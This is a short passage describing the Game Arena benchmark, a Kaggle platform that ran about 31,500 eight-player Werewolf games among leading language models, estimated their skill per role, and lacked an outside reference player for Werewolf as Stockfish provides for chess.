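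The largest public test of current models compares them only with one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kaggle platform that ran about 31,500 eight-player games of Werewolf. The players were leading models as of February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and none had been trained for the game. The platform estimates a model's skill separately for each role, because its overall win rate also depends on which roles it happened to receive.

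The platform also matches the models against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, to place their chess ratings on an outside scale. It has no such reference player for Werewolf, so its rankings for that game can show which language model plays best, but not whether any of them plays better than a program built on search or explicit beliefs.
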